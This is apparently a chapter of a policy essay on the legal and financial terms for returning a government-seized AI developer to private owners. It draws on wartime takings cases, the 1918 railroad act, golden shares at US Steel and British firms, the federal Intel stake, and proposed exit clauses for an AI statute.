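In 1942 the government took over a Chicago warehouse for about a year. General Motors had a twenty-year lease on the building and had fitted it out to store car parts. The company had to clear the space within days and keep paying its landlord about $40,000 a year. A jury awarded General Motors $38,597.86, roughly what an empty warehouse would rent for. The company had offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures.

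In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government should pay the rent a long-term tenant would charge someone who wanted the building for a short time. A tenant who has to move out and later move back would charge more than the ordinary rent, so a jury could consider the moving costs when it set the rent, though General Motors could not claim them separately. The government had to pay for ruined fixtures in addition to the rent. The Court reasoned that officials could otherwise take any property for short, renewable periods and pay the owner far less than the seizure had cost.

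The U.S. Supreme Court (1950) limited this rule in a case about Westinghouse, excluding moving costs because the government had kept extending its occupancy until the tenant's lease ran out. An AI developer might lose a similar claim if its data center leases expired during federal control.

The Kimball Laundry in Omaha worked for the Army from November 1942 to March 1946 and had to stop serving its regular customers. A jury set the rent at $70,000 a year and added $45,776 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The family that owned the laundry also wanted payment for the customers it had lost, but the trial judge refused to hear the evidence.

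The Supreme Court decided five to four that the government had to pay whatever the use of those customers had been worth. When the government buys a building outright, it usually owes nothing for the owner's customers, because the owner can take the business to another building. The Kimball family could not sensibly move theirs, because they would have had two laundries once the Army left. Justice William Douglas objected that the Army had never used the customers, and that the Court had refused to count lost goodwill in the General Motors case four years earlier. The majority replied that compensation depends on the owner's loss, whether or not the government has gained anything.

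Even so, the family could claim only for the years the Army was there, at roughly the extra profit the customers would have brought in each year. The ruling did not cover profit lost afterward while the family won them back. An AI developer could lose more in that later period than during the seizure, because business customers can often switch to another company's model with little effort, and they would have to if the government stopped serving them. Congress can pay more than the Constitution requires, and it might need to if it wants the company to survive after its return.

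An owner also has to prove with solid evidence that the customers had value. The Court thought customers could be valuable even to a business that was losing money, and suggested the business's gross income as a guide to their value. This would help AI developers that have large revenues but no profit.

In the laundry case, each side's valuation of the property undermined its own argument about what the customers were worth. The family valued its building and machines at about $650,000. Its average earnings of some $39,000 a year were only 6% of that, which looks like an ordinary return on the equipment and suggests that the customers added little. The government's experts valued the same property at about $450,000, which made the return 9% and suggested that the customers did have some value. This is a good reason to have one valuer set all three sums together, because a side that exaggerates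 one sum may then have to accept a less favorable figure for another.

The third case concerned operating losses. The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 while the government ran its mine in 1943. A lower court awarded it $2,241.26, mainly for extra payments to miners that a wartime labor board had called for. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in 1951, but no five justices agreed on a reason. Justice Hugo Black and three others thought the government should bear all the losses of a business it takes over, even if the owners would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have charged the government only for losses it had caused. The other four would have awarded nothing because the company had not shown that the seizure left it worse off.

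Suppose an AI developer was losing $10 billion a year before the seizure and loses $13 billion a year under federal control. Black would have made the government pay $13 billion a year and Reed only $3 billion. Reed's view seems fairer, because the owners would have borne the other $10 billion anyway. But it requires estimating what the company would have lost on its own, which is very hard for a business whose spending can multiply within a year. In 1918 Congress avoided the problem by covering all the railroads' deficits and keeping any surplus. That approach is probably better for an AI developer too, since the officials who decide how much to spend would also have to find the money.

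Rent is also difficult to set for an AI developer. Reed called the rental value of a working railroad for an uncertain period "an unknowable quantity," and said this was why the U.S. Congress had guaranteed the railroads' earnings instead. An AI developer's average income over the previous three years could easily be negative. In 1918, Congress let the President agree to a different payment if "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made a railroad's past earnings a plainly unfair measure, but nearly every AI developer would qualify for that exception. A yearly percentage of the company's value at seizure would be more workable. At 3%, a company worth $400 billion would receive $12 billion a year.

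The 1918 act also raised the government's yearly payment to a railroad when the railroad spent its own money on an approved improvement during federal control. An AI statute should do the same, or the owners would have no reason to invest more in the company until they got it back.

### Who may claim the company

If the government seized only the use of a company, the company goes back to its shareholders when federal control ends. People who bought shares during federal control have the same rights as other shareholders and benefit equally from anything the government pays the company.

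If the government bought the company, it has already paid the owners. It owes them no rent or damages, and they owe it nothing for improvements, because the next buyer will pay one price for the company with its improvements included. Congress then has to choose between an open sale and some preference for the former owners.

Congress has given former owners a preference before. Under a 1941 law, *To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property*, the original owner could buy back anything the government had taken and no longer needed, at its fair market value when it was returned. The government had to offer the owner that chance by the end of 1943, even if it still wanted the property. In the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congress kept the right for real estate but dropped the deadline. For equipment and other movable property, the President had to give the former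 owner a chance to buy it back where practicable, either at fair value or, if the government would accept less, at the highest price anyone else would pay.

Congress wrote these rules for buildings and machines, and the 1941 law barred the President from taking machinery that a working factory needed. The rules have also lapsed. Congress ended several of the 1950 act's main powers in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*, and a later table of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* lists the requisition section as repealed.

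A right to buy back a company at an appraised price is most valuable to its former owners when the appraisal is too low. Suppose appraisers value the company at $500 billion. If the former owners know it is worth $600 billion, they will buy it, and taxpayers will lose $100 billion. If they know it is worth only $400 billion, they will leave it with the government.

A right of first refusal would let the former owners match the best offer from anyone else, so the price would come from a real bidder. But it would also discourage outsiders from bidding, because studying a company this large is expensive and they would win only when the former owners thought the price was too high. An open sale avoids both problems and would probably raise the most money, but it gives nothing extra to owners who never wanted to sell and may have good reason to think the government paid them too little.

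If the government sells the company through a public offering, it can let everyone who held shares on the day before the seizure buy first, at the same price as the public. The former owners could then recover their stake, and no bidder would waste money preparing an offer that someone else could match. Congress might want to exclude any executives whose recklessness led to the seizure.

### An example with numbers

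Suppose the government seizes the use of a developer worth $400 billion. The government spends $60 billion at the start on chips and other equipment and returns the company after two years. The equipment loses value evenly over five years, and shares of comparable companies rise 15% during the two years.

If the developer had kept pace with those companies, it would be worth $460 billion, which can serve as a benchmark. Suppose it is actually worth $500 billion at return, including the equipment. Congress could choose among three rules for the betterment charge.

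The government could charge the owners nothing. It could charge them the depreciated cost of the equipment, which falls by $12 billion a year and would be $36 billion after two years. Or it could charge them half of the company's $40 billion gain above the benchmark, which would be $20 billion.

| Rule | Charge if the company is worth $500 billion | Left for the owners | Charge if the company is worth $250 billion | Left for the owners |
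|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $500 billion | $0 | $250 billion |
| Depreciated cost | $36 billion | $464 billion | $36 billion | $214 billion |
| Half the gain above the benchmark | $20 billion | $480 billion | $0 | $250 billion |

Suppose the company does well. If the government charges the owners the depreciated cost of the equipment taxpayers bought, they end up only slightly better off than investors in comparable companies, which seems about right. If it charges half the gain, it gets less than the equipment should still be worth. If it charges nothing, the owners end up $40 billion ahead of those investors, and most of that probably comes from the equipment.

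If the company is worth only $250 billion at return, it is $210 billion short of the benchmark. The depreciated-cost rule then looks harsh, because the owners have to pay another $36 billion on top of that shortfall. None of the three rules compensates them for the shortfall, so they would have to claim it as damages.

The owners should not automatically receive the whole $210 billion shortfall. If a rival's better model would have cost the company $100 billion anyway, the government caused at most $110 billion of the loss. Any rent the government paid must also be deducted. At $12 billion a year, the owners would already have received $24 billion. Investors in comparable companies got their 15% rise without any rent, so owners who received both the rent and the full shortfall would do better than if the government had never taken the company.

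Some of the damage, such as a canceled contract or a leaked trade secret, might be easier to trace than a fall in value. According to Lawfare, the AI developer xAI has made a related argument against a California law, saying that having to publish information about its training data would take its property without compensation.

These sums could be much larger for a real company. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports Anthropic's value at the price of its public offering that November. At that valuation, the shortfall would be almost $790 billion if the proportions were the same. A government facing such a bill would have a strong reason to dispute it for years or delay returning the company.

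### What each rule encourages

If the owners don't have to pay for betterments, they and any managers still loyal to them will ask for as much federal equipment as they can get. The government has the opposite incentive, so it might put new chips in its own buildings, lend them to the company, and take them back when federal control ends, leaving the company without the computing it has come to depend on.

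Charging the owners depreciated cost removes their incentive to ask for too much, but officials could order equipment that suits the government and make the owners pay for it. If the government spent the $60 billion one month before return, the company would owe $59 billion for chips it might not want. Writing off the cost over five years may also be too slow. If newer chips had cut the value of the old ones to $15 billion after two years, the owners would still owe $36 billion.

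Congress could fix most of this by letting the owners refuse the equipment. The government can unplug chips and use or sell them elsewhere, whereas a railroad had to keep a freight yard in the wrong place. Officials would then have a reason to buy only what the company was likely to keep. The government would lose some money because the owners would accept only the bargains, but that seems a reasonable price for more careful spending.

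Training a model is a harder case, because the owners can hardly refuse a new version of their main product. If the government spends $10 billion on a training run and the model is out of date a year later, the owners would still owe $8 billion under a five-year write-off. The charge should fall much faster for models than for equipment, perhaps to nothing within a year or two.

Sharing the gain would encourage the government to run the company well, but also to gamble with it. Suppose officials can choose between a cautious plan that leaves the company worth exactly $460 billion and a risky release that leaves it worth either $560 billion or $360 billion, with equal odds. The cautious plan earns the government nothing. The risky one earns it $50 billion if it succeeds and costs it nothing if it fails, for an average gain of $25 billion. The owners would end up with $435 billion on average,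 instead of $460 billion under the cautious plan. Congress may well have seized the company to prevent this sort of risk.

The government could also increase what it is owed by holding back the company's rivals. If the rivals' value rose by 5% instead of 15%, the benchmark would drop to $420 billion and the government's half of the gain would double to $40 billion. Managers who favored the owners could cheat the government, for example by delaying a new product until just after the valuation. If the product added $10 billion to the company's value, a week's delay could save the owners $5 billion.

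Congress could discourage gambling by making the government pay half of any shortfall too. In the example, the government would owe $105 billion if the company were worth $250 billion at return. But officials who stopped a dangerous project might then add billions to the government's bill, and a law about dangerous technology should not discourage them from stopping one.

Depreciated cost looks like the best of the three rules, provided the owners can refuse equipment and can pay over several years, as the railroads could after 1920. It also gives officials no financial interest in the company's share price. But officials would not benefit from running the company well either. The threat of damages might make them more careful if the money came from their own agency's budget. No agency could pay $100 billion, though, so Congress would pay for the worst mistakes.

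### Who sets the value

Rent, damages and the purchase price all depend on what the company is worth. That value could come from the stock market, independent appraisers or a court.

| Source of the valuation | If the shares are unlisted | If rivals are also under federal control |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Fails, because there is no current price | The company may have a price, but the benchmark fails |
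| Independent appraisers | Can still work, with wide disagreement | Lose their best comparisons |
| Court | Can still work, slowly | Has the same evidence as the appraisers |

A market price is quick to obtain and hard for either side to dispute, but it can change enormously within hours. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on November 19. They opened at $111.50, reached $114.99, and fell to around $95 by early afternoon. With roughly 18 billion shares, that drop cut the company's value by about $360 billion, almost as much as the whole developer in the example was worth. A statute should therefore use the average price over several months, ending before the seizure became public.

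Another problem with using the share price at return is that it includes any damages investors expect the government to pay the company. If they expect $50 billion, the shares will be worth about $50 billion more in total, and the company will look less damaged than it is. The Court pointed out in the laundry case that property the government has taken has no real market value apart from the owner's claim for payment. Anyone using the share price to calculate damages would first have to subtract the expected payment.

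When a company's shares are unlisted, the closest thing to a market price is the valuation at which private investors last bought in. OpenAI had not listed its shares by the fall of 2026. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described an investment of up to $30 billion that the company was negotiating in October. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in November that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, $150 billion more than the investors accepted. They bought less than 1% of the company. A recent valuation of this kind is useful evidence of what a company is worth when federal control begins, but it does not help establish the value when control ends, because few people would invest in a company while the government was running it.

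The benchmark fails if the government also controls the company's rivals. If it runs all the companies badly and each loses the same share of its value, the company in the example would be worth $250 billion, the benchmark would equal that amount, and the owners would appear to have lost nothing. Congress could guard against this by setting a fixed growth rate for the benchmark. At 7% a year, the $400 billion company would have a benchmark of $458 billion after two years. A fixed rate would not reflect booms and crashes, but the government could not influence it after the seizure.

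Appraisers can value a company without a market price, but they often rely on comparisons with similar companies. Those comparisons are no better than the benchmark when the government runs the whole industry. The 1950 act offers a model for choosing appraisers, in which the President and the former owner each picked one, those two picked a third, and the two sides split the cost. The experts' disagreement over a warehouse in the General Motors case was manageable. The government's expert valued the space at 35 cents a square foot, the company's experts at 43, and the jury settled on about 40. Experts would disagree much more about a company whose value depends on products it has not yet invented.

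If the third appraiser averages the other two appraisers' figures, each side gains by choosing an appraiser who will give an extreme one. Requiring the third appraiser to pick one of the two figures unchanged would be better, because an extreme figure would probably lose. The former shareholders should choose the owners' appraiser, because the government may have appointed the company's board.

A court can demand documents and question witnesses, and Congress cannot exclude the courts, since the Supreme Court held in 1893 that judges make the final decision on just compensation. But courts are slow: the Supreme Court sent the laundry case back for more evidence six and a half years after the Army moved in, and Pewee Coal waited almost eight years for a final decision on $2,241.26. The 1918 railroad act sensibly combined referees with a court. The referees set a figure first, and the Court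 of Claims had to accept it unless one side produced evidence against it.

The owners also need money while they wait. In 1918, Congress let the President pay a railroad up to 90% of the estimated sum while the two sides were still arguing. An owner who rejected the government's offer received 50% of it at once under the 1941 law and 75% under the 1950 act, and could sue for the rest. At 75%, shareholders who rejected a $400 billion offer for their company would receive $300 billion immediately.

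## Choosing which rights the government keeps

After the two sides settle their accounts, the government may still want some rights over the company. It can keep four kinds: claims on money, vetoes over particular decisions, duties the company must carry out, and the power to take control again.

All of these rights make the company less valuable to its next owners. If the government is selling the company, buyers will offer less. If it is handing back a company it controlled but never owned, the original owners bear the loss, and they could argue that the government has kept part of their property and should pay them for it.

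### How the rights work and what they cost

A warrant gives the government a share of any later rise in the stock, which is useful if officials fear they are selling too cheaply. Suppose the government sells a company as 4 billion shares at $100 each and keeps warrants to buy another 200 million at the same price within five years. If the shares reach $150, the government gains $50 on each warrant, or $10 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. Buyers will allow for this when they decide what to pay. If the share price typically varies by about 50% a year, each warrant is worth a little over $40 on the day of the sale under the standard option-pricing formula, ignoring interest. Buyers should therefore pay roughly $8 billion less for the company.

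The government's warrants roughly offset the $8 billion it appears to lose. A profit share works similarly, except that someone has to measure the profit, and the railroads spent the 1920s disputing the valuations on which theirs were based. Financial claims should last only a few years, because they exist mainly to correct a mistaken sale price, and while they last they give the government a reason to favor the company over its competitors.

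A veto also lowers the sale price, but the government gets no money back later. It usually takes the form of a golden share, which lets the government block specified decisions without owning the company. Suppose investors see one chance in four that someone will eventually buy the company at 40% above the market price. That possibility adds about 10% to the value of the shares, and a permanent ban on takeovers would remove it. For a company worth $400 billion, the government would give up nearly $40 billion for the veto. The veto may be worth that much, but officials could easily overlook the cost because no one has to approve it as spending.

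Duties of conduct include covenants, inspections and reports. A duty to do what the company would have done anyway adds little burden or benefit, as Dayton argued about the terms proposed for Conrail. A duty to maintain ordinary property can end after a few years, as Conrail's did after five years. A duty to guard something dangerous should last as long as the danger, though Congress would do better to replace it with a general law that also covers the company's competitors.

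If the government keeps the power to retake control, the company's value falls by an amount that depends on how much compensation investors expect. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and its profits grow at 3%. If investors want a return of 8%, it is worth $400 billion, which is $20 billion divided by the 5% difference. If they also see a 5% chance each year of a seizure that would cost them a fifth of their money, they expect to lose 1% a year. They will then want a return of 9%, and the company is worth only $333 billion, a loss of $67 billion. If the power ends after five years, the loss is about $20 billion. If investors are sure of full compensation, the loss is almost zero. Congress can therefore keep this power at little cost by fixing the method of compensation in advance and giving the power an end date.

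### The golden share in US Steel

Golden shares are rare in the United States. Other countries have typically used them when privatizing companies in strategic industries, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The American government obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. US Steel was already privately owned, but a statute could reserve the same rights over a company that the government was returning to private hands.

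US Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, close factories or reincorporate overseas, according to Fortune (2025). Some of these limits have exceptions, such as temporary shutdowns for repairs. The government can also block cuts to the investment Nippon promised, and can appoint and remove one director, according to Holland & Knight. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global understood that the government's share involved no equity, which would give it power over the company without a claim on its profits.

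Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the charter requires the written consent of Donald Trump, by name, while he is President, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. But a White House official said that later presidents could also hold the veto or choose someone to hold it, according to Newsio (2025). A drafter should give such a right to an office and state clearly how it passes to the next holder.

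In November 2025, Trump delegated the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Each man keeps his role for as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

By then the golden share had already changed a business decision. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that Trump would use the share to block it. It is hard to judge how often such a share affects a company, because a threat can be enough to stop a plan and managers who expect a refusal may never ask for approval.

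The share was still in force a year later, when US Steel was negotiating a new contract with the United Steelworkers. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes labor experts who thought the vetoes helped the union, because it entered the talks with job protections it would normally have to bargain for. The union might also win similar protections from a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, which has no golden share. But US Steel might be more reluctant to raise wages, because the vetoes could make it harder to change its investment plans if business worsened. The share also does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears about the sale.

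Bidders in a federal sale could offer less if the government keeps vetoes, because they would know about them beforehand. Nippon paid $55 a share for US Steel despite the vetoes, a 40% premium according to S&P Global, but it had made that offer in December 2023, before the golden share was part of the deal. US Steel's shareholders therefore received the agreed price, and Nippon bore the cost of the vetoes.

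Lutnick described the golden share as perpetual. A future administration could choose to give it up, but keeping it costs the government nothing.

### The federal stake in Intel

The government took a financial stake in the chipmaker Intel and agreed to stay out of most decisions. Under the August 2025 agreement, described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would speed up $5.7 billion in grants and pay another $3.2 billion under a program for making secure chips. In return, it would get up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company. Of these, 158.7 million would stay in escrow until Intel received the money for secure chips. If some of that money never arrived, the government would still get half of the remaining escrowed shares without paying for them.

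The government has no seat on Intel's board (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It must follow the board's recommendations when voting on nominees and proposals, but it may vote as it likes on anything that would break the agreement, hinder Intel from complying with it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception could be broad, since a company that depends on federal contracts and export rules has many dealings with the government.

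Voting the government's shares with the board keeps officials out of management, but it also protects managers from the other shareholders, because a large block of votes supports the board however badly it performs. Intel acknowledged that this arrangement would reduce other investors' influence. Congress used a better rule when it required rival railroads to vote their Conrail shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. A government that keeps shares in a returned company could follow the same rule.

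The government also received warrants for 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, and they expire five years after the deal closed. They serve more to penalize Intel for selling the foundry than to give the government a share of profits. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) valued the government's 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November, which implies share prices of about $141 and $55. At those prices, selling the foundry would have cost the other shareholders roughly $29 billion in June and $8 billion in November. If Congress wants to discourage a sale, a fixed payment would be more predictable.

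In exchange for the shares, the Commerce Department agreed to treat Intel's obligations under its main grant as discharged, as far as the law allowed. Intel (2025) reported amending the grant agreement a few days later to carry out the deal. The government gave up requirements on what Intel did in return for a financial stake. That trade seems odd if the grants were meant to get factories built, although the warrants give Intel a reason to keep its foundry.

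For the first year, the government could not sell its Intel shares. Since late August 2026 it has been allowed to sell them through offerings to many investors at once, but in November Phillips still counted all 433.3 million shares as the government's. The terms Intel disclosed do not set a date for selling them.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner has also sued over the deal, filing in federal court in Delaware on April 10, 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's internal notes from the case. According to the notes, Shapiro, who later became the government's director at US Steel, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Paisner says they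 gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A hearing is due on December 10.

Intel warned investors that a court or a later Congress might find its deal with the government unauthorized. If a statute listed the rights the government may keep, buyers would have less reason to worry about this, and officials would find it harder to demand other rights in private.

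### The talks about a stake in OpenAI

In June 2026, Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, reported that the administration and OpenAI had not settled the details of a possible deal. The idea seems to have come from OpenAI. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, wrote that the company had first approached the White House more than a year before and that its executives had suggested a 5% stake. That stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

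Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI would donate a stake of 1% to 5% to start a public wealth fund. Under the plan that Moon attributed to Sam Altman, other leading developers would also give 5%. Deutscher reported in July that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress. In October, Trump was still saying only that he might take shares in the leading developers.

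The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026) linked the talks to worries in Washington about the misuse of advanced models and about whether Americans would share in the profits. A stake would give the public some of the profits but would not prevent misuse. It could even make misuse more likely, because the government would profit from releases it might otherwise delay. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the temptation to favor one of them, but the government would still gain by protecting the group from newcomers.

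### How British vetoes aged

Britain kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatized in the 1980s and early 1990s, some of them with end dates. Its golden shares in the regional electricity companies of England and Wales expired in March 1995, and within about two years nearly all the companies had been taken over or had agreed to be. The vetoes had delayed the change of ownership, much as the limits on Conrail's buyers did. A government can also give up a veto before its end date. Britain did this at the carmaker Jaguar in 1989, more than a year early, so that Ford could buy the company.

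Other golden shares had no end date. Britain still has one in the defense company BAE Systems, as Holland & Knight notes, which it uses to limit foreign ownership and keep British citizens in charge. Its purpose has changed little since the 1980s. The case was weaker for the golden share in BAA, which owned Heathrow and several other airports and had been private since 1987. BAA's rules stopped anyone from holding more than 15% of the votes, and a minister could block the sale of its airports or the winding up of the company.

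In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that these restrictions broke the European Union's rules on the free movement of capital, because they could deter investors from other member countries. Britain argued that they were ordinary company rules that any private firm might adopt. It did not try to show that they served an overriding public interest, which suggests that officials could no longer easily explain their purpose. A group led by Ferrovial, a Spanish construction company, bought BAA in 2006. Three years later Britain's competition authority ordered BAA to sell three of its airports, the kind of sale that the golden share had let a minister prevent.

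The same court had let Belgium keep golden shares in two gas companies in 2002. The companies could act without the Belgian minister's prior approval. He could object only within a few weeks of hearing about a decision, and only to protect the country's energy supply, and the companies could challenge his objection in court. These European rulings do not bind Congress, but the Belgian rules are a good model for any veto because they make officials act promptly and give a reason, and they let the company go ahead if officials do nothing.

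### Rights over an AI developer

An AI statute might let the government keep five rights over a developer it returns to private hands. The durations below are guesses, but they are short because the technology changes quickly.

| Right | Kind | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Veto with a deadline | After two years, or earlier if a general law covers all leading developers |
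| Security standards for model weights | Duty of conduct | When a general law sets an equal standard |
| Limits on foreign buyers | Veto | After five years, unless Congress renews it |
| Guaranteed government access | Duty of conduct | After two years |
| Renewed control | Power to take control again | After three years, unless Congress renews it |

The company could give each new model to the independent panel for testing. The panel would have 30 days to object on grounds listed in the statute, such as the model's ability to break into protected networks. If it did not object, the company could release the model. Because the technology is dangerous, the panel should be able to extend the period once by naming the test it still has to run. But an open-ended review would let officials hold back a model without ever having to refuse it. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months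 and competitors don't have to wait, even a 30-day review could cost the company about a sixth of that revenue. A general law requiring competitors to wait too would remove this disadvantage.

Standards for guarding model weights are the easiest of the five to justify. A thief who copies the weights can harm people who never dealt with the company, and the company would not bear all of that harm. The standards should not expire on a fixed date, since old weights can remain dangerous after the company has stopped selling the model. Inspectors should be able to visit without notice, and the company should have to report a theft within a day or so. These rules do not give officials a say in what the company builds or sells.

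Limits on foreign buyers may add less protection than they seem to, because the President can already block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. The US Steel golden share came out of a national security review of a foreign takeover. The government can also restrict a model's export. Deutscher mentions export controls that the Commerce Department had placed on an Anthropic model and lifted at the start of July 2026. A separate limit on foreign buyers would mainly help where control of a company does not depend on its ordinary shares. At Anthropic, the limit would have to cover the two special shares that carry control, because a foreign buyer could otherwise gain control by acquiring only those.

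Guaranteed access would protect agencies that had come to rely on the company's models while the government ran it. Congress could require the company to sell these agencies up to 5% of its computing capacity at the price other large customers pay. The requirement could last two years, which should be enough time for an agency to find another supplier. It should not let agencies change the models or use them for free. Congress should also decide whether the company's usual limits on use apply to the government. Otherwise, a company that bans some kinds of surveillance, for example, would have to argue the point with its former controller.

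The government should be able to retake the company only on a narrow finding, such as that the company has lost control of a model or hidden the result of a required test. A standard as broad as "national security requires it" would let a President retake the company at any time. The panel should make the finding, but a model could do serious harm within days, so the President might have to act first. In that case, the government should return the company if the panel has not confirmed the finding within two weeks. The rules on compensation and exit that governed the original seizure should apply again. Otherwise, officials could escape them by returning a company and immediately retaking it.

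### Whether a company under vetoes has been returned

Security is a good argument for keeping more than this. The danger that led to the seizure could come back with the company's next model, and nobody can list every dangerous decision in advance. Officials who had given up their powers would need a new law from Congress, which could take months. USEC's promises to keep its plants open also lapsed when the company got into trouble, whereas a golden share with no escape clause would not lapse that way.

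The objection is that a company under broad, lasting vetoes is still under federal control. Trump said of the US Steel share, "That gives you total control," according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Says US Government Will Get 'Golden Share' in US Steel* (2025). He exaggerated, because the share does not let him make the company build a new mill or hire a particular manager. But a veto over closing a plant is in effect an order to keep running it, as Granite City showed. A veto over ending an AI product or moving researchers to other work would have the same effect.

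An official who holds a veto can demand something the statute never mentioned in exchange for consent. A President could approve a new model on condition that the company drop a lawsuit or give a political ally a contract. Stan reports that Shapiro, discussing a stake of only 10%, told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and warned that the government's shareholding could bring new restrictions abroad. An AI developer's foreign customers would have more to worry about, because they send it their private documents. If the government also keeps a lasting power to appoint directors, a court might treat the company as part of the state.

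The security argument is strongest for guarding weights and testing dangerous models, and neither requires a general veto. The argument doesn't justify vetoes over jobs, factories or the location of the head office, which make up much of the US Steel list. A reasonable test of private control is whether the owners can set the budget, choose the managers and launch an ordinary product without government permission. If they can't, the government still controls the company and should keep paying them rent. The rent would also give officials a reason to drop vetoes they no longer need.

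## Drafting the exit chapter of an AI statute and testing it

The rules on dates, money, the board and the government's remaining rights have to work together in one chapter of the statute. No American bill published by December 2026 seems to contain a full set of terms for returning an AI developer to private hands. Several do set an end to emergency powers over AI, and a drafter can borrow those provisions.

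### Exit terms in published proposals

The most detailed terms are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as part of a broader AI package turned into a standalone bill. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on an advanced model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," without taking over the company. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new written finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. A developer that applied to have an order lifted would get an answer within 14 days.

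To restrict a model for two years, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals (45 + 90 + 7 × 90 = 765 days), and would have to justify the restriction in writing eight times after the provisional order. Keeping Fannie Mae in conservatorship requires far less. But the bill does not limit the number of renewals, and the same official would issue, renew and lift the orders. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

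The bill would also make its orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the same section of the bill. If Congress passed the bill, a takeover statute that didn't mention that section might be unenforceable. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI.

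An older proposal, a 2024 model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, would have let the President declare an AI emergency for up to a year and seize model weights, according to the blogger thezvi's *RTFB*. A longer emergency would have needed approval from Congress. The group's director, Green-Lowe, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them, so a lower official could apparently use them first. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025), a later version, kept emergency powers. Requiring Congress to approve a long emergency is sensible, but ending an emergency does not by itself remove copied weights from government computers.

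The 2024 bill also told courts to rewrite any part they found unconstitutional so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. An exit chapter needs a rule that favors return instead. A court could easily strike down a takeover, and the owners would still need an inventory, payment and someone to sue. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) described a congressional report that warned of constitutional challenges to Senator Sanders's ownership bill.

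Sanders, with Casar, has also proposed a pause in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that the bill was gaining support, and described the permits that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue. The government would control when the pause ended, so if the department took three years to write its rules, the pause would last three years.

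Even a slow or weak rule may be better than none. According to Lawfare, the restrictions that officials placed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models in 2026 ended through informal negotiations, which left other developers with little guidance if they faced similar restrictions.

### A sample exit chapter

The eight clauses below are illustrative, not a finished bill. They are written for a statute whose other parts let the President take control of a developer, by seizing its use or by buying its shares, and create an independent Panel of seven experts. "The Secretary" is the official who runs the company for the government, and "the owners" are the people who held its shares on the day before the takeover.

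> Clause 1. End date. Federal control of the company ends at 12:01 a.m. on the day 24 months after it begins. Only a law that Congress passes after control begins may extend it. If a court strikes down the takeover, the company returns at once and the rest of this chapter still applies.

Precedent: the railroads' return on March 1, 1920. Main alternative: a set time after the emergency ends, as in the 1918 railroad act.

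> Clause 2. Early return. The owners or the Secretary may at any time ask the Panel to find that the company, under its own managers, would be no more dangerous than similar companies outside federal control. The Panel shall answer in writing within 45 days. If it makes the finding, the Secretary shall return the company within 30 days.

The exit chapter has a precedent in the 1943 60-day rule for returning seized factories. It would also name who decides whether the condition for return has been met, as was done for Conrail. The main alternative is to leave the decision to an official's discretion, as with Fannie Mae.

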